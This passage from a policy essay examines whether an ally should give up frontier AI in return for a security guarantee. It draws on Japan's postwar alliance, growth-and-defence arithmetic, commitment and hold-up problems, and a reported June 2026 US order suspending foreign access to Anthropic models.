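Japan gave up some independence in this bargain. In their 1952 conversation, Dulles told Shirasu that Japan would not be fully sovereign while it depended wholly on another country for protection. The United States governed Okinawa until 1972. Nakashima describes a secret agreement in 1960 that let American forces launch combat operations from Japan if war broke out in Korea, and a secret minute of 1969 that let them bring nuclear weapons back to Okinawa in an emergency. American officials have acknowledged paying millions of dollars to Liberal Democratic politicians, beginning in 1958.

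The alliance cost Japan some of its trade with China, which had been an important market. In 1951 Yoshida wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that "Red or white, China remains our next-door neighbor" (quoted in The Diplomat, 2023), and he expected geography and economic laws to prevail over ideology and trade barriers. Washington wanted to keep the barriers, and American officials welcomed Nobusuke Kishi as prime minister in 1957 partly because he was willing to reduce economic ties with China. Any estimate of what the alliance earned Japan should subtract this lost trade. An ally that today accepted American AI on condition that it avoided Chinese models would face a similar economic loss.

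### Japan's defence spending since the boom

In 1995 Japan still spent only 0.96% of GDP on defence, or about 1.3% including military pensions. It has since given up part of that saving. In December 2022 the cabinet set a target of 2% of GDP for defence and related spending by fiscal year 2027. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi's government later moved the date up two years, to the fiscal year that ended in March 2026.

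Japan still spends less on defense than NATO's members have promised. Their target is 5% of GDP by 2035, including supporting items such as infrastructure. In the 1960s the United States tolerated an ally that spent 1%, but it now presses its allies to carry much more of the burden. A guarantee that requires heavy spending saves the ally less money, so it can compensate for less lost AI income.

### From rearmament to frontier AI

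A guarantee reduces what an ally must spend on defence, so the fifth step of the argument should say that it supplies no income beyond that saving. The corrected comparison between Japan and an ally asked to forgo frontier AI follows.

1. Rearming would have cost Japan money, so staying lightly armed left it richer even before it received anything else.
2. The United States also opened its market to Japan, arranged loans and allowed technology to flow there.
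3. Those benefits were a gain for Japan, because it had no lost income to make up.
4. Frontier AI may earn money, so an ally that forgoes it may start with a loss.
5. The defence saving can cover that loss only up to the amount the ally would otherwise have spent on defence.
6. If the loss is larger, the protector has to add economic benefits.

If the protector adds economic benefits worth *b*, the earlier condition for accepting the bargain becomes

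*g* + *b* ≥ *s* + *y*.

A security guarantee is worthwhile if its value, plus any extra benefits, exceeds the security and income an ally gives up for it. Japan gave up no income and may have gained some, so its bargain could have been worthwhile even without extra benefits. An ally that would lose a lot of AI income might need large extra benefits.

Washington asked Japan to rearm, and Yoshida held back because he thought Japan would be better off. In an AI bargain, the protector would ask for restraint and the ally might resist. Japan also limited only its military. It kept its civilian industries and imported the best foreign technology it could get. An ally that gave up access to frontier AI would be more like a Japan that had agreed to do without foreign machine tools and transistors.

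The comparison with Japan better fits a milder bargain, in which the ally promises only not to train frontier models. Japan grew rich partly by licensing foreign inventions and applying them well, which supports the view that using a technology can be worth more than inventing it. But Japan could do this only because the inventions were for sale, and the ally would likewise need reliable access to the models.

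An ally could also invest what it saves on defence. If it invested the full 3% of GDP each year at a 10% return, its growth would rise by about 0.3 percentage points a year, at least at first. That is more than the growth it would lose by forgoing AI under Acemoglu's estimate or the IMF's low case, but less than the 0.45 points it would lose in the IMF's high case. This helps only an ally that would otherwise have to pay for its own defence, since Japan and most of NATO have had the saving for decades.

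The best evidence for relying on a security guarantee is that an alliance can give a protector reasons to make its ally prosperous. In the late 1950s the American ambassador in Tokyo, Douglas MacArthur II, warned that Japan might have to come to terms with the communist bloc if it could not sell its goods elsewhere. Eisenhower kept the American market open even though it hurt him politically at home. A protector that feared an ally might turn to Chinese AI would have a similar motive to offer it good models on good terms.

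That motive can fade. In 1971 President Nixon took the dollar off gold and put a 10% surcharge on imports, partly, as he later said, to "stick it to the Japanese". Japan's growth dropped from around 10% to 3% that year, though the oil crisis that began in 1973 helps explain why it stayed lower. The security treaty remained in force throughout, but Japan's favourable access to the American market depended largely on successive presidents' goodwill. An ally relying on economic benefits to make up for lost AI income would need them written into the agreement as firmly as the promise of defence.

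## How a gap in economic growth can become a gap in military power

Japan grew much faster than the United States in the 1950s and 1960s, so it became stronger relative to its protector. An ally that gave up frontier AI might instead grow more slowly than its protector and its rivals, which could over time make it harder to defend and less worth defending. Forgoing AI would then reduce both the ally's income, *y*, and the value of the guarantee, *g*.

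### From output to weapons

A bigger economy yields more tax at the same rates, so its government can buy more weapons and hire more soldiers without taking a larger share of people's income. AI could weaken this link a little, since many governments tax wages more heavily than profits and AI may shift income towards profits. More income also pays for more research, and some of the engineers who do it can also work on weapons. Factories matter most in a long war, when armies can use up in months the shells, drones and missiles they stockpiled over years.

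AI can also strengthen armed forces directly. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon singles out two likely uses: better targeting of conventional weapons and hacking the computer systems that armies depend on. An ally without its own models could buy military AI from its protector, but Tech Policy Press' *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* points out that the buyer inherits the foreign developer's design assumptions, training data and operating limits.

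*AI Sovereignty* (2026) presents a qualitative model of competition between states that treats AI as an instrument of national power. It concludes that countries without their own AI risk a strategic disadvantage. The model cannot show how large that disadvantage would be, but simple arithmetic gives some idea.

Suppose two countries each have an economy of $1 trillion and spend 3% of GDP, or $30 billion a year, on defence. One grows by 10% a year with frontier AI and the other by 2% without it. After ten years the first economy is $2.59 trillion, about 2.1 times the size of the second at $1.22 trillion. If both still spend 3%, the faster-growing country's defence budget is $78 billion and the slower-growing country's is $37 billion. The slower-growing country would have to spend 6.4% of its GDP to match the other's budget.

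Their armed forces would differ by less than their budgets, because weapons last for decades. Over the ten years the faster-growing country spends about $526 billion and the slower-growing one $335 billion, or 1.6 times as much, and both still own many of the weapons they started with. Soldiers' pay also tends to rise with national income, so the richer country gets less for each dollar. But if the growth rates persist, the ratio between the economies doubles about every nine years and reaches 4.5 after twenty years.

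Few economists expect AI to add eight percentage points a year to growth. The table repeats the calculation for other estimates, assuming in each case that the slower country grows by 2% a year and gets no benefit from AI.

| Growth that AI adds to the faster country | Its size relative to the slower one after ten years | Share of GDP the slower one needs to match 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 points (Cerutti and colleagues, high case) | 1.05 times | 3.1% |
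| 1.3 points (top of the OECD range) | 1.14 times | 3.4% |
| 8 points (the example above) | 2.1 times | 6.4% |
| 28 points (explosive growth of 30%) | 11 times | 34% |

On the two lower estimates, ten years without AI would barely change the military balance. The slower country could make up the difference by spending an extra 0.1 to 0.4% of GDP on its military, far less than the increases NATO members have already promised. The argument that slower growth undermines the guarantee therefore holds only if AI adds much more to growth than the task-based forecasts suggest.

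### How well wealth turns into military power

Paul Kennedy's *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* (1987), a history of the leading states since 1500, is the classic account of wealth and military power. Kennedy argued that states whose economies grew faster than their rivals' tended to gain military power as well, usually after a lag. He also argued that leading powers often weakened themselves by taking on more military commitments than their economies could support. Because changes in military power usually lag changes in growth, an ally might feel no less safe for years after its growth fell behind.

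Total output can be a poor measure of strength. Britain won the Opium Wars after sending 7,000 troops against a Chinese army of 800,000, even though China's GDP and defence budget were more than twice Britain's. In *The power of nations*, Beckley (2018) argues that scholars should subtract what a country must spend to feed, police and protect its own people. He approximates what remains by multiplying GDP by GDP per head. The Strategy Bridge's *The Topography of Geopolitics* traces the idea behind this formula to the economic historian Paul Bairoch.

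Beckley's proxy, which multiplies output by output per head, magnifies a growth gap. If both populations stay the same size, a country with 2.1 times the output also has 2.1 times the output per head, so its score is about 4.5 times as high. That figure deserves little weight because it comes from squaring one number. Kitchen (2026), in *Methods of National Power Analysis*, warns that quantitative rankings of power can give false confidence.

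Governments also choose how much of their wealth to turn into military power. Japan, for example, kept its defence budgets small during its boom. A protector whose economy grew by 10% a year might spend the extra income on pensions rather than its military.

Good ideas also take time to become weapons. Fearon gives the example of an AI that works out how to make swarms of drones fight extremely well. A country would still have to build the factories and solve many small production problems, and its armed forces would then have to learn to use the drones. Fearon suspects that the largest military gains from AI will go to whichever country uses it to make its defence industry far more efficient, and that this depends more on a country's government and society than on its AI. That fits Ding's view of technological leadership, and it means an ally might keep up militarily without training frontier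 models, though not without access to them.

### Whether a lead grows or fades

The examples so far assume constant growth rates. In practice, the leader's advantage might fade as others copy it, or it might reinforce itself. In the RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) modelled a leading and a following economy to find out when each would happen. Three feedback loops can widen the gap in his model.

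- Better AI speeds up research on the next AI, which he calls an intelligence explosion.
- Wider use of AI produces experience that improves it, and the improved AI then spreads further.
- Higher income pays for more chips and data centres, which allow still wider use.

Copying, saturated markets and slow construction work against all of them.

Sytsma ran thousands of simulations in which the leader had a head start of 3 to 24 months. The follower caught up in 20 to 24% of them, depending on the length of the head start and how quickly investment responded. In 39 to 62%, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. In the remaining runs, the gap kept growing, but the leader was only about 30% richer on average after 20 years.

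Those percentages depend on the model's assumptions and are not forecasts. An intelligence explosion was present in 96% of the runs that reached a 100-fold gap. Sytsma drew the strength of that feedback loop evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, and any positive value means that a technological lead reinforces itself, so five in eight runs assumed a self-reinforcing lead from the start. The model also assumes that AI can fully replace human workers and that nobody loses control of it. Its more useful finding is that a gap can become permanent without an intelligence explosion, though this happened rarely and took longer.

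It is unclear whether rivals can copy each AI breakthrough quickly or will find catching up ever slower and more expensive. Sullivan and Feldman (2026), in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, treat this as one of the main uncertainties in AI strategy.

### Relative gains

An ally growing at 2% a year would be 22% richer after a decade, even if its protector grew faster. Economists would usually call a bargain a success if it left both sides better off. Many scholars of international relations would also ask which side gained more, because a state can use its larger gain to threaten or pressure the other. They call this a concern about relative gains.

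Relative economic gains matter a great deal between an ally and its likely attacker, but less between friends. Belgium, for example, has little to fear from a boom in the Netherlands. A pact between an ally and its protector would not bind the likely attacker. If China kept developing and using frontier AI while Japan did without, Japan would depend more on American help each year.

The gap between the ally and its protector reduces how much the United States needs Japan, though it does not make an American invasion likely. The ally would therefore need the guarantee more and have less reason to trust it.

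### The commitment problem

A commitment problem arises when a deal fails because one side will later be strong enough to break it and cannot bind itself now to keep it. Suppose an ally gives up frontier AI this year in return for a promise of defence that lasts for decades. The ally falls behind from the start, but the protector mostly has to do its part later, if a war comes, and no court can force it to fight.

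A protector keeps its word largely because the ally could otherwise withdraw benefits such as military bases, trade, chip-making equipment and diplomatic support. If the ally produces a tenth of the two countries' combined output, and its economy grows by 2% a year while the protector's grows by 10%, its share will fall to about a twentieth after ten years. The protector would then lose much less, relative to its own size, by breaking its promise. Damage to its reputation with other allies might still restrain it, unless those allies had fallen behind too.

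The ally can allow for this by multiplying the guarantee's value by the chance that the protector will keep its word. In the earlier example, the yearly loss from forgoing AI overtook the defence saving after six years if growth was 0.5 percentage points lower each year. If the ally's estimate of the chance that the protector will keep its word also fell by 5 percentage points each year, the loss would overtake the saving after about four and a half years.

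The rate of 5 points is invented, and it should depend on the growth gap. If AI added only 0.1 points to growth, the protector would hardly pull ahead, and the ally would have little new reason to doubt it. If AI added 3 points, lost income would make the bargain a bad one for the ally within about a year, before its trust had fallen much. The commitment problem therefore matters most to an ally that accepts the loss of income because it cares far more about security.

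### Vassal's Wager

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025) takes this reasoning to its extreme. The paper assumes that no international agreement stops dangerous AI development and that AI comes to do most AI research. The country with the best AI then improves it fastest, so its lead grows until it has a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to overcome every other state. Superpowers race to gain this advantage, and middle powers are too weak to compete or to stop them.

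A middle power can still side with one superpower and hope that it wins, a strategy the paper calls Vassal's Wager. The strategy succeeds only if four things happen.

1. The patron develops superintelligence before its rivals.
2. It keeps control of the system.
3. It avoids a devastating war with the losing superpowers, which might attack before it is too late.
4. It respects its ally's sovereignty afterwards, although nobody could make it do so.

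If each of these four had a 70% chance of happening, given that the earlier ones had happened, all four would happen only about 24% of the time. The 70% figure is only an illustration, but all four together can be unlikely even when each is fairly likely.

Some allies have leverage at first. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea provide parts of the AI supply chain that the superpowers cannot yet replace, and could delay the superpowers' AI programmes by refusing to sell. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* predicts that the superpowers will build their own supply chains within a few years.

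The wager is a weaker argument against forgoing frontier AI than it first appears, because if a middle power cannot win the race anyway, it loses no military power by promising not to enter. The paper does show that a guarantee from a superpower with superintelligence would depend entirely on that superpower's goodwill. The paper's reasoning also relies heavily on the assumption that AI will automate AI research. It offers no detailed forecast for a world where progress levels off before then, though it warns that foreign companies might then automate much of a middle power's economy and weaken its diplomatic position.

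### An economy with 99% of world output

Forethought similarly expects American companies to develop superintelligence and run it in American data centres under American law, which would leave the United States economically dominant. It suggests that the country might, for example, produce 99% of world GDP.

At ordinary growth rates, such dominance would take a long time to reach. The United States produces about a quarter of world output today. If it grew by 10% a year and everyone else by 2%, its share would reach 99% in about 75 years, or in about 23 years if it grew by 30%. Forethought has in mind an "industrial explosion", in which AI and robots build more robots and factories without waiting for human workers, so it must expect even faster growth or lower output elsewhere.

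Until then, the United States would need its allies. Forethought thinks it unclear whether the United States or China will develop superintelligence first, or which would win the industrial explosion that followed. Allied chips, money and diplomatic support could decide the outcome. After an American victory this support would matter much less, and Forethought worries that the United States could then cut its allies off from frontier AI with little harm to itself. It suggests that allies use their bargaining power while they have it.

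*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) also raises the possibility that a small American lead could compound into a much larger one. It notes that foreign governments might be extremely worried about how the United States would use that lead. An ally could share this worry without expecting an attack, since a protector that dominated the world economy would have little need to consult other countries.

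### Why the gap may not open so far

AI's gains may spread to allies that keep access to it. If the protector grew by 10% a year and an ally using the same models by 8%, the ratio of the protector's economy to the ally's would rise 1.2-fold over ten years, instead of 2.1-fold. Forethought hopes allied factories and skills will produce this outcome. Even in its less hopeful scenario, where allies fall far behind, their citizens could be very rich by today's standards.

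A dependent ally can also keep some influence. The United Arab Emirates gave up hopes of full technological independence in return for privileged access to American models and large data centres. Chatham House calls the country a valued partner, not a vassal state, because it brought money, energy and a useful location to the negotiation. But those assets would lose much of their value if the American economy grew many times larger, and the deal gave the Emirates access to AI, not just protection.

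Nuclear weapons put a firmer limit on what a richer state can do. Before 1945, a state's ability to defend itself depended on the size of its forces, and so on its population and economy. Fearon argues that this is no longer true of any state that can reliably strike back after a nuclear attack. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population, 7% of America's, and a minuscule economy, yet the United States cannot safely invade it, and economic growth from AI would not change that.

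Some writers on AI disagree. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) collects their claims, including Leopold Aschenbrenner's that a lead in AI would be "decisive even against nuclear deterrents". An attacker could escape nuclear retaliation only by destroying nearly all of its enemy's weapons at once or stopping nearly all of them in flight. Fearon points out that a first strike would depend on thousands of uncertain steps and that nobody could test it beforehand. The defender could add decoys, move its weapons around, isolate its command systems from outside networks or smuggle bombs into the attacker's cities in advance. Fearon concedes that an AI able to control people's minds would defeat these measures. His argument seems stronger because it starts from specific military problems, while the opposing claims rely on abilities that nobody can yet describe.

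But Fearon's reassurance covers states with nuclear weapons, and most American allies gave up the chance to acquire them. Britain and France can rely on their own arsenals, and Forethought advises middle powers that can already retaliate with nuclear weapons to keep that ability as a source of leverage. Japan, South Korea and Germany rely on American security guarantees. Fearon also expects AI to help states seize territory from non-nuclear opponents, though he guesses it will help defenders more, since attacking troops have to cross open ground.

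Because of nuclear deterrence, these allies worry less about whether their protector can defend them than about whether it will. Fearon compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, won by the side willing to run the greater risk of nuclear war. Greater wealth does not make a protector more willing to accept the destruction of its own cities. If an ally mattered less to the United States because the ally's economy had fallen behind, the United States might risk less to defend it.

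A richer protector could still defend its allies better in other ways. Suppose that protecting an ally costs the United States 0.5% of GDP a year. After ten years of 10% growth, the same spending would be only 0.2% of GDP, so American voters might resent it less. The overstretched powers Kennedy described had the opposite problem, since their commitments grew faster than their economies. Faster American growth would reduce the burden of keeping the guarantee as well as the harm to the United States from breaking it. An ally with useful bases near a rival Washington feared could probably rely on its protector for longer than one valued mainly for its economy.

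### When the ally has most to bargain with

An ally that expects its protector to pull ahead should bargain early. In Sytsma's simulations, the follower gained much more from adopting policies while the gap was small than from trying to stop the leader later. Sytsma found that an intelligence explosion was generally hard to change through intervention once it was under way, although followers could delay or avoid a gap that came from investment and wider use.

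Finke's five-year treaty term would limit the ally's lost income, but the ally would negotiate the renewal from a weaker position. If the protector grew 10% a year and the ally 2%, the ally's economy would be about 31% smaller relative to the protector's than when it signed. The ally would do better to ask for much of its compensation at the start, because a stronger protector can break a promise more easily than it can take back a factory it has built in the ally's country.

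## The protector's power to cut off an ally's AI

The commitment problem takes years to develop, because the protector first has to outgrow its ally. An ally that depends on the protector's AI is vulnerable much sooner, because the protector can have the models switched off within hours. The United States cut off its allies this way in June 2026, and also cut off its own citizens.

### Hold-up and weaponised networks

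In economics, hold-up means using a partner's dependence to demand better terms after the partner has committed. Suppose a health ministry spends $2 billion rebuilding its hospitals' records and booking systems around one American model. Before signing, it can compare offers, so the seller cannot charge much more than the next best model is worth. After signing, switching to another model would cost, say, $1 billion. Whoever controls the model can then raise the price by nearly $1 billion, or demand a favour worth as much, and the ministry will still lose less by giving in than by switching.

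A ministry that foresees this will use less AI, or pay extra for a system it can easily move. The risk of hold-up therefore does harm even if nobody makes the demand, and the seller loses sales too. Companies usually protect themselves with long-term contracts that a court can enforce. A foreign ministry can sign such a contract with an American AI company, but it does not bind the American government.

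In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explain how governments exploit this kind of dependence. Many international networks run through a few hubs, because each new user gains most by joining the hub that others already use. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or shut others out (the "chokepoint effect"). One of their main examples is SWIFT, the Belgian company whose messaging system banks use for international payments. In 2018 SWIFT suspended several Iranian banks after the United States reimposed sanctions, although the European Union opposed them.

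Frontier AI fits this account well. A few American companies sell the best models, and foreign customers usually send requests to the company's computers without holding a copy of the model. If the company cuts off access, these customers can no longer use the model. Open-weight models have no such hub, because each customer can keep a copy.

Hold-up also changes the earlier condition for accepting a bargain, under which the guarantee plus any economic benefits has to outweigh the security and income the ally gives up. If the ally expects later demands and interruptions to cost it *h*, the condition becomes

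*g* + *b* − *h* ≥ *s* + *y*.

An ally that has promised not to build its own models should expect a larger *h*, because it has given up one of its alternatives.

### Why AI access makes better leverage than a defence pledge

Threatening to abandon an ally's defence is too drastic for most disputes, such as a quarrel over tariffs, so the ally has little reason to believe the threat. Suspending the pledge for a month would do no direct damage unless an attack came in that month, but the ally and its enemies would doubt the pledge long afterwards.

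An ally would notice the loss of AI on the first working day. The earlier worked example assumed that an unprotected ally faced a 1% yearly risk of a war that would destroy half its GDP, so a month without protection costs the ally about 0.04% of a year's GDP on average. If the ally lost frontier models and fell back on open ones four months behind, and AI added 1 percentage point a year to growth, a month would cost about 0.03%, which is roughly the same. If AI added 10 points a year, it would cost nearly 0.3%, or about seven times as much as a month without protection. These figures leave out the disruption of switching models at short notice, which might well be the larger loss at first.

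A protector can also withdraw AI in small amounts. It can delay one model, switch off one ability, or exclude one country's companies while serving another's, and it can reverse any of these steps within days. It can adjust troop levels too, but moving a division takes months and the effects can last for years. When the United States withdrew a third of its soldiers from South Korea in the early 1970s, Seoul started a nuclear weapons programme.

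The law also makes a defence pledge slower to withdraw. The treaties that bind the United States to NATO, Japan and South Korea all require a year's notice before a member can leave, though a president can weaken the pledge much faster by casting doubt on it. Washington needed only a letter to one company to cut off access to AI.

### The cut-off of June 2026

Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey's *Access is Not Safety* reports that on 2 June Anthropic opened Project Glasswing to European organisations, including NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency. Glasswing gives selected organisations access to Claude Mythos, a model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software, so they can repair their own systems. It is unclear how much of this access had begun before the order. Republic World's *G7 Leaders Discuss ‘Trusted Partners’ Access to Cutting-Edge US AI Models* reports that Anthropic had already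 given Mythos to organisations in more than 15 countries, including power and water suppliers. But a month later, a European Commission spokesman was still talking about gaining access.

The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Mythos 5 or Fable 5, whether they were abroad or in the United States. Fable 5, which Anthropic had just released to the public, is the same model as Mythos 5 with stronger safeguards. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the models might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to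 foreign military intelligence* (2026).

Anthropic could not reliably tell foreigners from Americans, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available. The government then restored access in stages.

| Period | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Until 12 June | Customers worldwide | Selected organisations in several countries |
| 12 to 26 June | No customers | No customers |
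| 26 to 30 June | No customers | About 100 American organisations |
| From 1 July | Customers worldwide | American organisations, with foreign partners still waiting |

The 26 June exemption covered a list of organisations and their foreign employees, according to the letter quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. The listed organisations were American and ran or defended critical infrastructure. A German engineer at a listed American power company could therefore use Mythos again, but a German power company could not.

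The order probably ended on 30 June, although Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey give 1 July. In a post quoted by Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026), Anthropic said on 30 June that Commerce had lifted the controls and that it would begin restoring access the next day. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* reports that Anthropic was still working with the government on access to Mythos for its international partners.

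In return, Anthropic agreed to give government agencies earlier access to future models and to report malicious use, according to Republic World's *US Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic's Most Advanced AI Models*. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if the company broke its commitments.

### The legal basis

Lutnick relied on two provisions of export law, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A regulation against helping the military intelligence services of certain countries lets the department send a company an "is-informed" letter, which notifies it that a particular export now needs a licence.

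According to the law firm Mayer Brown, the order was new in two ways. The department treated an AI model itself as a controlled item, whereas a January 2025 rule had covered only model weights. It also treated use over the internet as an export. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that letting a foreigner use software remotely, without receiving a copy, is not an export. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought the department lacked that power.

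Legal opinion on the order was divided. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, judged the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using a rule about particular countries to require a licence for every foreigner. One of Anthropic's customers, a company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. A court ruling against the government would weaken the threat to allies, while the bill on remote access would strengthen it if passed.

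Neither allies nor the American departments that deal with them most had a formal part in the decision. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through an interagency review, according to S&P Global (2026). Ordinary licence applications go to the State, Defense and Energy departments, but Kessler said "is-informed" letters do not need their sign-off. Four House members, two from each party, had asked Lutnick who in the administration would decide whether to restore access, and by what criteria (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

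### The reported refusal to exempt allies

Leaders of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, met in Evian, France, three days after the order. Human Events' *Trump admin will not give G7 allies access* (2026) relayed a New York Post report that the administration would not give the other members access to the models. An unnamed official told the Post that exempting even these allies would be completely illogical, according to vc.ru's *Премьер-министр Великобритании запросил у США доступ к Claude Mythos и Fable* (2026). The Post also reported that the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, had asked for an exemption, but his spokesman denied this to Politico. Reports of the refusal rest on anonymous sources, but they fit the terms of the order, which made no exceptions for allies.

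In public, the administration was more accommodating. A White House official said it had "an open line of communication" with allies, and Lutnick discussed access for "trusted partners" with some of the delegations. Diplomats told Reuters that these partners might be countries or companies. Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026) reported that President Macron pursued the same idea with the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI. In The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026), European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen argues that Europe and America both benefit if Europeans can safely use the best models, because their financial systems are linked.

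Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank, told Fortune (2026) that the order was "inaugurating an era" in which the United States would use its AI as a weapon against traditional allies. Others expect permanent tiers of access. An Economist leader, reprinted in The Straits Times as *AI has granted America vast new powers*, suggests that America may keep the most capable systems for itself, let allies have the next best, and sell a handicapped version to everyone else. According to Key's *What Trump's Anthropic AI ban means for Britain*, *Europe 2031*, a report by European researchers and investors, puts Britain in the top tier because it shares intelligence with the United States, and most of Europe in the second.

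### How allies have responded

Allies kept cooperating and asking for access. In late June, with the order still in force, the European Union and several European governments joined Pax Silica, the American initiative to secure supply chains for AI. On 1 July a Commission spokesman welcomed further talks with Anthropic but said that European legislation was "not up for negotiation", according to an Axios report reposted by Ya Libnan. He said the EU could meanwhile use one of OpenAI's cybersecurity models. An official from the United Arab Emirates asked Washington to include trusted partners in decisions about controls, so that controls would not be imposed from outside.

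An executive at the Canadian AI developer Cohere described the governments' approach as working with the American system where they could and building around it where they couldn't. Building around it requires computers. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey favour a joint model like the one proposed in the Oxford blueprint, and point to new techniques that let data centres in different countries work on the same training run, though they acknowledge that nobody has yet demonstrated the newer ones at the scale of the largest models.

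They also argue that access alone gives a customer no say in how the developer trains and tests its models. Regaining access to Mythos would not have given Sweden, their example, any influence over a model that later behaved alarmingly in a cyber test.

Two days before NATO's leaders were due to meet in Ankara on 7 July, Stanciuc (2026) predicted in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* that the question of who would get the most capable models would be discussed only informally. European governments were demanding access while building their own AI for defence. The US government used its control again in September, when it temporarily stopped American developers from giving new models to Britain's AI Security Institute.

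### Food standards and the British technology deal

In September 2025 Britain and the United States announced a Technology Prosperity Deal, with new data centres as one of its main parts. Leicht told 80,000 Hours that the deal had not worked well. That December the American side brought food safety standards into the negotiations. Key wrote in June 2026 that the deal was still on hold.

Food standards have nothing to do with AI, but they matter to American farmers who want to sell in Britain. Trade negotiators often link unrelated subjects, and Britain could have done the same. Linking the two subjects was also not hold-up in the strict sense, because Britain had not yet rebuilt much around the deal and could refuse the demand without dismantling anything. Refusing would have been harder if Britain had already tied its hospitals and tax offices to the promised technology.

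The deal's troubles also had other causes. When OpenAI paused a British data-centre project in April 2026, it cited copyright rules and energy prices, according to Leicht. Both would have been problems regardless of what British supermarkets sold. No report in this case suggests that Washington threatened to cut off models that Britons were already using, or to weaken its defence of Britain.

Leicht concludes that an ally should make its agreements with AI companies rather than governments, because a government can go back on a deal over a dispute in an unrelated field. But the June order stopped a company from serving customers it wanted to keep. Leicht responds that a company with data centres in an ally's country would lobby Washington to exempt that ally, which is part of the reasoning behind access parity deals. His interviewer cited a Wired report that the order was partly a reaction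 to Anthropic giving Mythos to a South Korean company that the administration linked to China. If so, Anthropic's dealings with an ally helped cause the cut-off.

### Reasons to discount the June order

The order lasted only 18 days and did little damage. Fable had been on the market for only a few days, so few businesses depended on it, as Key notes. If AI progress adds 1 percentage point a year to growth, an ally set back by four months of progress for those 18 days would have lost less than 0.02% of a year's output. The real loss was smaller because Anthropic's older models and its rivals' models stayed on sale. But an ally deciding how far to rely on American AI also has to consider how long the next interruption might last, when more of its economy would depend on the models.

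American users lost the models as well. The Economist suspects that the administration aimed the order at foreigners to get Anthropic to switch the models off for everybody. Leicht adds that Fable's absence did not violate access parity, since no market had it. Both points fit the first two weeks, but the exemption of 26 June restored Mythos only to American organisations.

Washington may also get better at cutting off only foreigners. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), another law firm's advice to clients, recommends that companies identify which foreign employees can reach such models, directly or through other software. If developers and their customers learn to check nationality reliably, a future order could spare Americans and would meet less resistance at home.

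American companies lose money when they cut customers off. The Economist reports that 80% of Anthropic's consumer use is overseas. Customers can turn to open-weight models, many of them Chinese, and the United States depends on Dutch lithography machines and Taiwanese chip factories. These factors make a long cut-off of all allies unlikely. They protect less against a short cut-off or one aimed at a single country, because the government makes the decision while the company bears most of the cost. Anthropic objected to the order from the first evening but needed more than two weeks to get it lifted.

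The best reason to doubt that June was a case of coercion is that Washington asked allied governments for nothing, and its conditions were for Anthropic. The order showed that the United States could cut off its allies quickly, and the food-standards dispute showed that it would use a technology deal to seek unrelated concessions. There is no public case yet of the United States threatening to switch off models that an ally already uses unless the ally gives way on something else.

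### Guarantor and coercer

A state can coerce an ally while protecting it. The United States forced Britain out of Egypt in 1956 and pressed South Korea to end its nuclear weapons programme in 1975, and both alliances survived. Key points out that Britain still depends on American technical support for its Trident nuclear missiles. An ally can tolerate pressure in one field if it trusts the protector in another, as Japan did when Nixon taxed its exports but kept the security treaty.

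AI is harder to separate from defence than Japanese exports were. Anthropic had offered Mythos to NATO, among other organisations, and NATO members wanted the model to protect their own networks. A protector that withdraws such a model in a trade dispute also makes its ally easier to attack. Washington has already withheld military technology from allies in disputes, for example when it removed Turkey from the F-35 fighter programme.

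An ally that gets both its defence and its AI from one protector risks losing both at once. Suppose that in any given crisis there is a 10% chance that the protector will fail to defend the ally and a 10% chance that it will cut off the ally's AI. The chance of losing both is 1% if the two have unrelated causes, but it could be as high as 10% if both would follow from the same quarrel with a president. Buying AI from several countries would lower that risk, but the main alternative to the United States for frontier models is China.

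The Economist's account of Britain's nuclear programme suggests why an ally might want to keep its own capability. The United States stopped helping the programme after the Second World War and resumed cooperation in the 1950s, once Britain had developed its own technology. By then, American officials had little to gain from withholding what Britain already knew. An ally that promises not to build frontier AI gives up this way of persuading its protector to share.

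## Language, culture and control of data as reasons for a national model

Some governments fund their own AI models for reasons that would remain even if Washington promised never to cut off its allies from American AI. They want AI that works well in their language, fits their culture and laws, or keeps sensitive data out of foreign hands. Officials often call all of this sovereign AI, meaning AI models, data or computing that a state controls itself, but a country can achieve one of these goals without the others.

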